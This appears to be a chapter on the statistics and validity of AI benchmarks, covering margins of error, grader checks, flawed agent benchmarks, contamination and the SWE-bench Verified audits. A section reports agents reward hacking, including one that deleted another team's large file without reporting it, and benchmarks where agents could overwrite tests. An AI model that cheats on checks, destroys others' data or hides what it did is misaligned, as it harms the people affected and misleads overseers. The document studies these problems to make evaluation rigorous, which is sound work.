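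### How many items a score needs

Even well-chosen items are only a sample, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, so

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors either way. For a model that scores 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, and the margin is about ±2.5 points. With 100 items it is ±7.8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 narrows it by only about 1.2 points. Wei's minimum of 1,000 is a sensible compromise for a general benchmark, though a buyer choosing between models that score 50% and 85% could manage with far fewer.

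The formula gives a misleading standard error of 0 when a model passes everything or nothing. For example, a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time would still fail 20 attempts in a row about 12% of the time. Ruling out a 10% success rate at 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, and 10% was the threshold in Gekker and colleagues' example of an attack on infrastructure. This calculation also requires the attempts to be independent and typical of the real task.

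Items often come in clusters, such as ten questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong, so they are worth less than ten separate questions. If the answers within a cluster of m items have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3 between answers on the same passage, the variance of the average score is 3.7 times what it would be if the items were independent. An evaluation with 1,000 items is then only as precise as one with about 270 independent items, and the margin of error for a score of 80% grows from ±2.5 to ±4.8 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same question, by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases.

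The same paper cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40–60% too small. If a published margin is ±2.5 points, the true margin could then be between ±4 and ±6, which is large enough to invalidate many claims that one model beats another.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 1,000 items. If the two had taken separate sets of items, the margin on the difference would be ±3.6 points, and a lead of 3 points could easily be luck. But they took the same items, and usually both will find the same ones hard. Evaluators can make use of this by comparing the models item by item. Here is one way the results could have turned out:

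| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 |

The models agree on 910 items, so A's lead comes from the other 90, of which A wins 60 and B wins 30. The variance of the difference on a single item is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so the standard error of the average difference is √(0.0891 / 1,000) = 0.0094. The margin is now ±1.9 points, which puts A's lead between about 1 and 5 points.

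Calculating a paired margin takes no extra testing if the evaluators have kept the results for each item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the difference between each pair of models, the standard error of that difference and the correlation between their scores. If evaluators publish only averages, readers can't calculate the paired margin and have to use the wider, unpaired one.

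*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also gives a formula for working out the number of items in advance. In its usual textbook form, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level,

number of items = 7.84 × variance of the difference per item / d².

In the example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 780 items with a paired comparison and about 2,900 per model with separate sets. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 7,000 even with pairing. Many benchmarks are much too small for that, so a one-point lead on them is not good evidence that one model is better.

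Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Six models make 15 pairs, and a test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers all the models in one statistical analysis, with the paired and clustered methods as special cases, and applies it to six models and 1,497 questions.

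### Repeated runs and the wider class of items

Running each item several times reduces the error that comes from a model's own randomness, but not the error that comes from having chosen these items and not others. With k runs of each of n items,

variance of the average = (variance between items + variance within items / k) / n.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 items. The total variance of 0.16 might consist of 0.10 between items and 0.06 within them. The margins, in points, would be:

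| Runs per item | For these 100 items | For the wider class of such items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.8 | ±7.8 |
| 10 | ±1.5 | ±6.4 |
| 100 | ±0.5 | ±6.2 |

A hundred runs would measure the model's average on these items almost exactly, but would leave nearly as much uncertainty as ten runs about how it would do on similar items. After the first few repeats, evaluators usually gain more by writing new items. They might still want more repeats for other reasons, such as to find out how consistently the model gets an item right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's wording is) just to make scores steadier. Lowering it changes the behaviour being measured.

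The two columns correspond to benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, the central distinction in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show there that the two need different calculations. The simple standard error gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Readers can't interpret the margin unless the evaluator says which accuracy it applies to.

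Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. Roughly, these give each language model an ability and each item a difficulty, much like item response theory, and treat the items as random draws from a larger population. They tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated accuracies were similar to plain averages, but the margins for generalized accuracy were narrower, partly because the method makes more assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data.

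A mixed model also can't widen the class of items to which the results generalize. For GPQA-Diamond, that class is questions like those in GPQA-Diamond, not everything a scientist does. If the developers collected whatever items were handy, the items may not be a sample from any clear population. For a small team, a paired comparison with clustered errors is probably enough. A mixed model is more attractive when the team has results from many models and wants to know which items are problematic.

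### Whether a pass means the task was done

These calculations assume the scores are correct. If the scoring program marks failures as passes, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. This risk is greatest with agent tasks, where the result may be a changed database or a folder of code instead of a single number.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides such faults into violations of task validity and violations of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the target capability. A broken website violates this, because a capable agent will fail. Outcome validity means that a pass shows that the agent did the task. A test that accepts faulty code violates this.

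The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is meant to help developers find these faults. It covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results, and it draws on earlier reports of faults and on 17 agent benchmarks, mostly ones that leading AI companies had used. Applying it to ten of those benchmarks revealed problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. The table gives some of the cases.

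| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching and a model grader accept some wrong answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
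| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

Tests of code can fail in subtler ways. In one SWE-bench task, the model had to repair a function that fits curves to data with missing values. The benchmark's test only covered rows in which both values were missing, so an incorrect repair could pass even though it would fail when just one was missing. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that weak tests affected about 5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified but made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. When many scores are close, a small error in the average can change a ranking substantially.

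Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. In BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, a check of 500 tasks found errors in 11.65% of the reference queries. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the scores for these errors and estimated that the leading system, with a published score of 74.9%, could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth. That range is probably too wide, because it comes from comparing the systems' separate margins of error even though they all took the same items. The correction also assumes that every answer marked wrong on a faulty item was actually right, which is too generous.

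They applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while it was in development. The scoring program had counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the database never carried it out. That mistake alone had raised scores by 32.5%. Agents could also directly access a server that they should have been able to reach only through the website under attack. Fixing such faults reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the improvement.

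This is good evidence that the checklist can find serious faults, but it is one case, and Zhu and several colleagues had built CVE-Bench themselves. Outsiders using the checklist might miss faults that a benchmark's developers would recognise. The findings on the other benchmarks describe the versions available in 2025, which their maintainers may have repaired since.

### Control submissions

Submitting work whose correct score was already known would have revealed many of these faults. An agent that does nothing should score zero, but on τ-bench's airline tasks it scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time, scored 35%. A second control agent, which output the whole database, scored 40% because the scoring program only checked whether the reply contained the right text.

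In some tasks the agent should leave the booking alone, such as when a customer asks to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The scoring program then has to check not only that the booking is unchanged, but also that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it was refusing.

Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a trivial agent's score, using a plain search engine. Running a trivial agent takes very little work, so there is hardly any excuse for omitting its score.

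Evaluators also need controls that should pass. If a reference solution fails, the task is broken or the grader is too strict. A correct solution in an unusual form tests whether the grader accepts only the answer its developers expected. Evaluators can also plant one realistic mistake in a good solution and check that it fails. Rerunning these controls before each evaluation would catch changes like the ones that broke OSWorld's browser tasks.

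### Checking a model grader against people

Zhu and colleagues say evaluators should have evidence of a language model's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people before relying on it as a grader. They found a WebArena item that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the model grader marked the answer correct.

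To check a grader, evaluators can have at least two people mark a random sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. They should then report how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. A single agreement figure can be high even when the grader seriously distorts the pass rate. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model's true pass rate is 60%, the measured rate will be 56%, which is close enough for many purposes. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

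If the error rates are known, evaluators can correct the score:

true rate = (reported rate − wrong answers accepted) / (1 − wrong answers accepted − right answers rejected).

In the second case this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.02. The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the model under test as on the sample. A grader that favours one model's style needs a separate check on that model. The error rates are estimates, so the corrected score has a wider margin of error than the original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a method by Feng and colleagues (2026) for calibrating an imperfect grader to certify that a failure rate is below some limit.

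### Inspecting passes for cheating

An agent can also pass by exploiting the scoring, for example by tampering with the grader or reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Developers call this reward hacking. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which reports the share of runs in which agents from 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

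*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A scoring program that measured only free space would have counted this run as a success.

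The tests are small, so models with similar rates may not differ. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

These rates measure propensity to cheat. Evaluators can't simply subtract them from a capability score, because an agent may cheat and still fail, and it may cheat more on one kind of task than another. But if two models both pass 70% of a benchmark and one of them often cheats, their abilities may be very different. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (July 2026) studied 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

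Evaluators therefore need to read the records of what agents did, at least for a random sample of passes. If they inspect 60 passes and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 5% of all passes, assuming they would have recognised it. That assumption is doubtful, because both human inspectors and model graders can be unreliable at spotting cheats (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks, chosen so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes detection reliable for the planted shortcuts, but evaluators still have to look for any others.

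### When models write the items

Writing, checking and replacing items takes so much expert time that developers increasingly want models to do it. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of existing benchmarks and had them write 16,669 items on computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's beliefs. A panel of at least ten models answered the items. Automatic checks, including a model that looked for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, removed about 11% of the items.

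The share of rejected items ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. Skill at answering questions was only moderately related to skill at writing them, with a correlation of about 0.37, so the model that tops a leaderboard isn't necessarily the best one to write items. Zheng and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is how closely getting a particular item right tracks doing well overall. Models with more rejected items tended to write items that discriminated less, with a correlation of −0.62.

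That second correlation rests on six models, which is too few to establish a relationship. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to +0.39. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-lowest share of rejected items, yet its remaining items were among the worst at separating models. Validity and discrimination need separate checks because an item can be correct but too easy to be useful.

A newer system produced better items by starting from material that people had already labelled. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to find suitable datasets, design tasks, and write and revise items. The system produced 16 benchmarks of 200 items each, all involving images or audio as well as text. Human reviewers judged 96% to 100% of the reference answers in each benchmark to be correct. The new benchmarks produced lower scores and larger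 gaps between models than the benchmarks they came from, even when the originals were close to saturation.

The reviewers used GPT-6.1 Sol to help check the answers, so they may have missed errors that the model didn't detect. With 200 items, a score of 80% has a margin of about ±5.5 points, which is enough to reveal only large gaps. The system can produce more items, but that won't correct a mistake it makes repeatedly.

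Developers can make a benchmark harder by studying a model's wrong answers and writing new items that target the same weaknesses. This is efficient, but it may be unfair to that model, because another model with different weaknesses could score higher without being better overall. Developers who want to compare models should base the revisions on several of them, or leave the model that guided the revisions out of the ranking.

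## Validating an evaluation through prior use

Evaluators save a lot of expert time by adopting an existing test instead of writing a new one. The test may also come with published results and a list of known faults. Validation through prior use means treating this record as evidence about the test's quality.

### Adopting an evaluation or building one

With an established benchmark, an evaluator can immediately compare a model with dozens of others. A new evaluation can fit the evaluator's decision more closely, and no model has trained on it, but nobody knows its faults yet. An agency that wants to know whether a model handles ordinary Python maintenance better than last year's could probably use an existing test. A hospital that wants a model to prepare its insurance requests probably couldn't, because the forms and rules are too specific.

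Using both an established benchmark and new test items is often sensible. A company could run a public coding benchmark to check that its testing software works and to see roughly how the model compares with others, then base its decision on 50 items written from its own projects. If the model scores 80% on those items, the margin of error is about ±11 points, which is precise enough to tell a good model from a poor one.

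A record of use can contain five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What an evaluator can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Whether a new score is high or low compared with other models | Whether the scores reflect the target capability |
| Human baselines | How models compare with the people who took the test | How people with other training would do |
| Faults found by users | Which items to repair or drop | How many faults nobody has noticed |
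| Independent replication | Whether other people get the same score with the same method | Whether the method is sound |
| Successful predictions | Whether scores forecast something outside the test | Whether the forecasts hold for newer models |

A benchmark can be popular without having been validated, since many papers may quote the same score without anyone rerunning the test or reading its items. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding ability for well over a year, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) only estimated how long a developer would need for each task and did not measure how often developers succeed.

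### What adoption by researchers shows

The first half of Wei's definition of success, use in breakthrough papers, mostly concerns how benchmarks spread. He observes that a big paper has usually claimed a victory on a successful benchmark, as the paper on the BERT language model did on GLUE. He offers to run his own benchmarks on other people's models, because people whose models do well will promote the benchmark. He also recommends winning over managers, who will ask their staff to use it.

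This advice is good for getting a benchmark adopted, but it favours benchmarks on which somebody's new model looks good. Low use is equally weak evidence of poor quality. Wei's benchmark of histopathology images (pictures of tissue under a microscope) got only 40 citations, which didn't surprise him given its specialised subject.

The community's trust, the other half of the definition, is more informative, at least when it comes from people who have examined the benchmark closely. Researchers who keep disagreeing with the grading will drop a benchmark, as Wei did with Natural Questions. But people may also trust a benchmark because everyone else seems to. Popularity is therefore a good reason to look for reported faults and replications, and the evaluator can then judge the benchmark on those findings.

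### The selection steps in official guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, divides adopting a public benchmark into several steps. The evaluator first surveys public benchmarks and records what each is meant to measure and how that relates to the evaluation's objective. The evaluator then checks the benchmark's stated purpose against how its developers built and validated it and how others have used it.

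The evaluator then has to determine whether the benchmark measures the target capability directly, measures something related, or predicts an outcome that matters. A direct measure should cover the range of relevant tasks, while a related one needs a supporting argument, such as one based on threat models or expert knowledge. The guide also recommends checking whether others have reported results on the benchmark, which can help with "validation and contextualisation".

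Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the NIST draft recommends considering item-level results alongside averages and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. When evaluators publish item-level results and transcripts, later users can look for faults in the evaluation as well as quote its score.

Published scores make new results easier to interpret, since a score of 62% means more to someone who knows that last year's best model scored 40%. They also let evaluators validate their setup by testing a model that already has a published score and checking whether the results match. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, staff at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, validated their setup for that coding benchmark by reproducing the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

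The network's guide suggests a similar check on an exploratory set of about two to five items, partly because a provider may be running a degraded version of the model. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get three or fewer out of five items right about a quarter of the time, so a check this small can reveal only gross failures.

A score that matches an earlier reported one is evidence that the evaluator's software works. The benchmark may still fail to measure its target, because two teams using the same faulty answer key will get the same wrong result.

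An evaluation that has worked well for one use may not work well for another. Princeton University researchers examined whether agents can tell when they are likely to fail. Grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, distorted this measurement more than they distorted accuracy, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. On a subset of the benchmark without the known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

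### Comparability and elicitation

A new score is comparable with an old one only if both evaluations used the same scoring and similar prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model with an even chance of solving each item on each attempt scores 50% on average with one attempt, but 87.5% with three independent attempts if one success is enough.

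Tools and the surrounding software can matter even more. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software that connected the model to the code. A new model's score of 20% could therefore look like a large advance or a decline, depending on which GPT-4 score it was compared with.

Some differences in how an evaluation is run have little effect on scores. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, reports that developers used different subsets of the 500 tasks because some didn't run reliably on their computers. GPT-5's published result covered 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covered 489. Epoch AI uses 484 and calculated that leaving out the other 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But scores rose significantly when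 Epoch AI upgraded its software and token limits in February 2026. It gave the evaluation a new version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

The simplest way to make results comparable is to test every model in the same way. The SWE-bench website's default view of Verified does this by using the same agent software for every model. This can conflict with eliciting each model's full capabilities, because a standard prompt may suit one model and hold another back. The network recommends always keeping the scoring the same, but standardising prompts and settings only as strictly as the evaluation's purpose requires.

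Suppose an older model scored 60% with a simple prompt, and a new one scores 72% after a week of prompt adjustments. The evaluators run the new model with the old prompt, and it scores 65%. The new model is 5 points better than the older one with the same prompt, and the adjustments added another 7. The older model might also have improved with a week of adjustments, so the evaluators can't attribute the full 12 points to the new model being better. They can report both of the new model's scores, using 65% for the comparison and 72% as the better estimate of what it can do.

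Elicitation also uses up items, because evaluators who adjust a prompt on the same items they report results on may fit it to those items. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final result. If a team reserves a quarter of a 500-item benchmark, it has 125 items left, and a score of 80% has a margin of error of ±7 points. With a large benchmark, it would make more sense to adjust the prompt on a hundred or so items and keep the rest for the final result.

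### How use wears an evaluation out

The longer people use a public benchmark, the more likely its items are to get into training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks. They found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Part of that gap may instead be because problems that often appear online are easier.

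Developers can also train a model for a benchmark without using its items. If the benchmark consists of Python bug reports, they can train the model on thousands of other Python bugs. This may make the model better at that kind of work, but its score becomes weaker evidence of general programming ability. Comparisons between models also become less fair, because one developer may have trained for the benchmark much more than another.

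Selective reporting has a similar effect, even if every published number is accurate. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A developer who runs the benchmark five times and reports only the best result will overstate the model's score by about 2.3 points on average. Developers can also choose which benchmarks to mention, so their announcements will overrepresent those on which the new model did well.

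### Fresh copies of old tests

Researchers can find out how much repeated use has weakened a test by writing new items with the original procedure and comparing scores on the old and new items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program identifies what a photograph shows. Researchers had been trying to improve their scores on the same images for years, so many people suspected that the programs had become too closely fitted to those images.

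Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If years of reuse had produced false progress, the later improvements should have shrunk on the new images. The drop more likely occurred because the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues chose images whose labels human annotators agreed on more often, most of the drop disappeared.

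GSM1k, a 2024 copy of GSM8K by Zhang and colleagues, gave a less reassuring result. Some language models scored up to 8 points lower on it than on GSM8K, while the leading ones scored about the same. Uneven losses like these can change a ranking. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 72% drops below one that stays at 75%.

Neither experiment provides a standard correction for other benchmarks. A fresh copy also has its own sampling error, and its authors can never perfectly match the original's difficulty. How the loss varies between models is therefore more informative than its average size.

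### Hardt's case for rankings

The ImageNet result is important to Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a book on benchmarks. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. He has studied why they drove progress despite their faults, and much of his answer concerns rankings. A model's accuracy depends on arbitrary details, such as how hard the chosen images are. If these details affect all the models similarly, they change the scores but not the ranking.

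In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt tested whether model rankings on ImageNet hold on a different dataset. They built *ImageNot*, which is about as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different, and trained the main types of image-recognition model from the previous decade on it. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, so a researcher could have used ImageNet to choose the best model for ImageNot, but not to estimate its accuracy there.

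This is good evidence about image recognition, where researchers usually trained competing programs on the same data. But language-model developers choose their own training data, so models can differ greatly in their prior exposure to a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argued in 2024 that one family of models may look better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. They proposed giving every model the same relevant training just before the test.

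That makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders can't usually retrain a commercial model freely. It also changes the question. A buyer wants to know how well the product works now and may not care how well it would work after more training.

Even a perfect ranking of models isn't enough for some decisions. An official who must stop the release of any model that succeeds in 10% of attacks needs to know the success rate, and a ranking won't help much. Rankings are also unreliable when models have similar scores, since a small change in the test items can reverse them.

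### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

The original SWE-bench, the Python repair benchmark described earlier, came out in 2023. Its tasks come from real fault reports and their fixes, and the model can't see the tests. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken. However, developers wrote them to check a particular fix, not to recognise every correct solution.

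OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 experienced developers to remove the unfair tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then examined each of 1,699 tasks and rated how unclear its report was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. If any of the three found a serious problem, OpenAI discarded the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

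GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version and 16% on the original. An easier mix of tasks could have explained some of the increase, so OpenAI also compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within these groups too, which suggested that OpenAI had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. It also published all the developers' ratings and warned that models had probably already trained on some of the material.

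The benchmark became a regular feature of model announcements. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Epoch AI was confident that only 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

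The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks audited, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", although the report didn't include that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task didn't describe. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others that the same programmer had fixed at the time.

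OpenAI chose 138 tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed, or 16%, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so a leading score of 80.9% left little room for improvement.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the report didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to release notes that described the setting. To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recalled parts of one task and its exact fix when given only the task's identifier.

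GPT-5 had the answers when it questioned the models, so another model checked whether its questions had revealed too much. The examples are strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added. Its conclusion that improvements no longer reflected real progress is convincing for a difference of a few points near 80%, but would be much less convincing for the difference between 40% and 80%.

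OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement after checking it for contamination and finding fewer and milder cases, but it did not audit the tests until later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Of the 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be.

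The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model must have passed at least a third of them to reach 80.3%. This is possible because some tests accepted incomplete solutions, and a model might also guess or remember an unstated requirement. An audit that looks only at failures will therefore miss many of the faults that raise scores.

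The 2024 validation was unusually careful, but it relied mostly on people reading the tasks. The later audit also had records of a strong model repeatedly failing particular tasks, which were a good guide to the faults. Prior use can therefore provide evidence that is unavailable before release, if someone examines the results in detail.

### Private sets, repair and retirement

According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST programme launched in July 2026 limits contamination by testing models on private data they couldn't have seen beforehand. It starts with models that handle both images and text. The data may not stay private, though, because testing a commercial model through the developer's service sends the developer the questions. Evaluators should limit the number of runs, replace questions over time, and get the developer to agree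 in advance not to keep the questions or train on them.

Ganhotra criticises companies for advertising results on internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check. One example is GPT-5.5's score of 73.1% on a benchmark whose contents OpenAI hasn't disclosed. He wants every leaderboard to come with an "audit trail" that covers what reviewers checked and removed, which hidden requirements the tests contain, and what the developers did about leaks, and that includes a second score for any cleaner subset. An independent auditor could produce most of this for a private test without publishing the items.

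Comparing a model's scores on public and private sets, as Manning suggests, requires many items. With 250 items in each set and scores around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about ±7 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A repaired evaluation should have a new version number and a list of the changed items. If only the scoring has changed, evaluators who saved the models' answers can regrade them without running the models again. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either of its 2026 audits. Other people therefore can't remove the faulty tasks OpenAI found and recalculate the scores.

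Evaluators should decide when they would retire a benchmark before that decision affects a model they favour. For example, a team comparing models that score 3 points apart could stop using a benchmark for that comparison once known faults or a test on a fresh copy could change the difference by 3 points. The benchmark might still show whether a small model can program at all. Any replacement needs the same audit, ideally before anyone recommends it.

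### Agreement with other benchmarks

Another way to judge a benchmark is to see whether it ranks models in the same order as others on the same subject. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs.

Suppose one benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs of models, two (A and B, D and E) are in opposite order in the two rankings and eight are in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

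A tau of 0.6 is weak evidence with only five models. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 would agree at least this well with the first benchmark, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time. Tau also ignores the size of the differences between scores, so reversing two models half a point apart counts as much as reversing two that are 30 points apart.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, released in January, used tau as one of three measures of benchmark quality. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks. Their agreement measure is a benchmark's average tau with the others in its field. The second measure, discriminability, is higher when models' scores are further apart:

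discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / average score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

The third measure is based on how often a smaller model gets an item right that a larger model from the same family gets wrong. If r is the share of comparisons in which this happens, the measure is e^(−12r), so 1 means it never happens. Qian and colleagues also combine the three measures, giving the third slightly more weight. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

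| Benchmark | Agreement | Discriminability | Larger models do better | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 had the best combined score despite agreeing least with comparable benchmarks. SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, had the worst combined score, although it agreed quite well with comparable benchmarks. Its third score implies that a smaller model beat a larger one in about 12% of comparisons, which suggests a possible problem with its items that agreement alone would not have revealed.

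The other two measures also have weaknesses. Discriminability divides by the average score, which favours hard benchmarks. Models' scores ranged from 49% to 87% on MATH-500 and only from 11% to 32% on IFBench, but IFBench got 0.31 for discriminability and MATH-500 got 0.16. The third measure favours very hard and very easy benchmarks, because a smaller model can't often beat a larger one if the smaller one hardly ever succeeds or the larger one hardly ever fails.

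Qian and colleagues also used their measures to select about 35% of the items. This subset ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a tau of 0.93. Random selection achieved 0.91, with a variation of 0.04, so using the measures made little or no difference to the ranking. It did make the ranking somewhat more stable when they repeatedly resampled the items.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. For example, if every test in a field uses the same awkward answer format, they may all favour the models that handle it best. Reused data can have the same effect, and Bean and colleagues found that many benchmarks take items from older ones. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both took their tasks from the history of software projects, and both had tests that rejected correct solutions, so agreement between them could have reflected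 this shared fault.

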